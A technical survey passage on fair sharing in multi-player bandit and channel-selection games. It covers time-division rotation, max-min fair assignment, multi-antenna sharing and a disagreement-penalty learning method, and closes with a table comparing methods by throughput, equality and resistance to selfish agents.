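When channels differ in quality and nobody knows by how much, agents can take turns on the good ones. Liu and Zhao (2009), in *Distributed Learning in Multi-Armed Bandit with Multiple Players*, analyse a rule for this, time-division fair sharing, in a setting where each channel is worth the same to all M players. Each player estimates which M channels are best and moves through them in order. The players start at different points so that no two use the same channel at once. If the four best channels are worth 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 per round, four players each average 0.7. If each player kept a single channel instead, one would get 0.9 and another 0.5.

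Rotation requires more learning than a fixed assignment. With six channels, a player assigned to the second-best one only has to identify that channel, so there are six possibilities. A player that rotates among the best four has to identify all of them, and there are 15 possible sets of four. Even so, the group's regret over T rounds grows only in proportion to log T, which is the best possible order, and the players share it equally. They can use any suitable single-player bandit rule, and they don't all have to use the same one.

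The running example has too few channels for this, but the agents could add two quiet turns to the two channels and rotate through all four. The rule doesn't protect them from a player that stays on the best channel. That player collides with each of the others in turn, and if their estimates count collisions as poor rewards, they learn to avoid that channel.

### Helping the worst-off agent

Rotation can waste value if agents disagree about which channels are good. *My Fair Bandit* (2020), by Bistritz and colleagues, instead studies max-min fairness in multi-player bandits. The goal is to give each agent its own channel so that the lowest reward any agent gets is as high as possible.

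Suppose two agents value two channels as follows:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 10 | 4 |
| **Agent B** | 5 | 1 |

The total reward is highest, at 11, when A uses channel 1 and B uses channel 2, but B then gets only 1. The max-min assignment swaps them, which raises the worst-off agent's reward from 1 to 4 and lowers the total to 9, a loss of 18%. The loss can be far greater. If A valued the channels at 100 and 2, and B at 2 and 1, the max-min assignment would raise the lower reward from 1 to 2 and cut the total from 101 to 4.

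Taking turns improves on the fixed assignment. In the first example, the agents could use the max-min assignment in 90% of rounds and the other assignment in 10%. Each agent's reward would then average 4.6, which raises both the lowest reward and the total.

Learning a max-min assignment is harder than learning the one with the highest total. Game of Thrones can find the highest total because a total is the sum of the agents' separate rewards, but the minimum can't be split up this way. *Near-Optimal Privacy-Preserving Learning for Max-Min Fair Multi-Agent Bandits* (2023) points out another difficulty, which is that there are typically several max-min assignments and the agents must all settle on the same one. Once the worst-off agent's reward is as high as possible, the others can often swap channels without changing the minimum. In the paper's method, agents first estimate their rewards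 and then find a fair assignment through a distributed auction. No method can have regret that grows more slowly than log T, because the problem includes the ordinary single-player bandit as a special case. Earlier methods had already come close to this rate.

Max-min fairness also gives agents a reason to misrepresent their values. If A in the first example behaved as if channel 2 were worth only 0.5 to it, the swap would appear to leave the worst-off agent with 0.5 instead of 1. The rule would then keep A on channel 1, where A gets 10 instead of 4.

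Max-min fairness cannot rank fixed assignments when agents outnumber channels. In the running example, at least two of the four agents get nothing under every fixed assignment, so the lowest reward is always 0, and leaving every channel idle scores as well as any other assignment. The criterion becomes useful only when agents can share channels over time, and it then favours a rota.

Equal shares are much easier to reach when a channel can serve several users at once. In *SILP*, Iellamo, Coupechoux and Khan study radios with several antennas that divide each channel's capacity among the antennas using it. If too many antennas use a channel, its total throughput falls. Through learning and imitation, the radios reach an equilibrium that is efficient and max-min fair. For example, if four radios have two antennas each, and each of two channels works best with two antennas, then every radio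 uses one antenna and two radios share each channel. This outcome depends on cooperation, because a selfish radio could get more throughput by switching on its second antenna.

### Aiming for the equal but wasteful equilibrium

Instead of changing who transmits when, learners can aim for the symmetric mixed equilibrium, which ordinary learners move away from. Michou and colleagues make it attractive with their penalty on disagreement, which pulls each agent towards the group's average. If xᵢ is the list of agent i's probabilities of using each resource and m is the average of these lists over all agents, the penalty is

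(ρ/2) · Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − m‖²,

where ρ sets its strength. They add this to the potential, measured in costs, which the agents try to lower. If all agents have the same probabilities, the penalty is zero and has no influence on what they do, so the symmetric equilibrium stays where it was.

The penalty has to outweigh what agents gain by becoming less alike. If each additional user raises a resource's cost by β, any ρ above β is enough. If the cost rises unevenly, ρ has to be larger. When ρ is large enough, the combined function has a single minimum, at the symmetric equilibrium, and agents that keep descending the function reach it from any starting point.

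An agent can't see the others' probabilities, but it can estimate the average from the number of users on the resources it chooses. If it uses a resource with probability x and finds L users there, including itself, its estimate of the average for that resource is

[x + (L − 1)/x] / N.

An agent records x/N in rounds when it doesn't use the resource. Suppose four agents each use a road a quarter of the time. An agent that meets two others on the road records about 2.06, and one that stays away records about 0.06. Single estimates are far off, but they average out to the correct value of 0.25. The agent has to know N and see how many others used the resource, not just whether it collided with someone.

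Michou and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance from the equilibrium after t rounds is at most a constant times t^(−2/3). The bound on how much any agent could gain by changing its strategy shrinks like t^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many rounds. Both bounds apply to the strategies used in round t, wherever the agents start.

All the agents have to use the method. Michou and colleagues give an example with two roads, where the cost of using a road equals its number of users. Player 2 always takes road A. Player 1 would do best to always take road B, at a cost of 1, but the penalty moves its behaviour towards player 2's, and it ends up taking road A with probability 1 − 1/ρ. At ρ = 2 this is half the time, so its average cost is 1.5.

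The same pull limits what a bully can gain. If both players used the method, each would also have an average cost of 1.5, so player 2 gains nothing by refusing to move when ρ = 2. With a larger ρ, player 2 would do worse, although player 1 would suffer just as much. As a safeguard, Michou and colleagues suggest that an agent permanently drop the penalty once its regret grows too large. In this example, player 1 would then move to road B, leaving player 2 alone on road A.

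The theorem doesn't cover the channel-selection game, because it requires every additional user of a resource to lower the payoff from using it. Staying quiet gives the same payoff however many agents do it, and a third agent on a channel doesn't lower the payoffs of the first two, which have already collided. Even if the method worked there, it would lead the four agents in the running example to an expected payoff of 0 and a throughput of 41%.

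### How the methods compare

Throughput in the table refers to play after the agents have settled.

| Method | Throughput | Equality | What it requires | Resistance to selfish agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Back-off rule with a common signal** | 100% | Nearly equal with many signal values | Common signal; agents notice collisions and free channels | None: a bully can win a channel at every signal value |
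| **Bourgeois convention** | 100%, but the contest can cost as much as the channels are worth | Equal chances, unequal shares | Agents know N, c and δ, and which channels have a holder | Exact equilibrium |
| **Egalitarian convention** | 100% | Equal, apart from who goes first | Two agents and one channel; agents know c and δ | Exact equilibrium |
| **Market convention** | 100% if there is a slot for each agent and none left over | Equal | Common signal; an authority that sets the price | Equilibrium if the price is right |
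| **Courtesy with a quota** | 100% if there is a slot for each agent and none left over | Equal | Common signal; monitors that recognise and punish agents | Approximate equilibrium for patient agents |
| **Time-division sharing** | 100% on the chosen channels | Equal if agents value the channels alike | Agents rank the channels and start at different points | None |
| **Max-min assignment** | Every agent has a channel, but the total value may be low | Best for the worst-off agent | At least as many channels as agents | Agents can gain by understating values |
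| **Disagreement penalty** | 41% in the running example, if it worked there | Equal | Agents know N and see how many others use a resource | Limits a bully's gain at the learner's expense |
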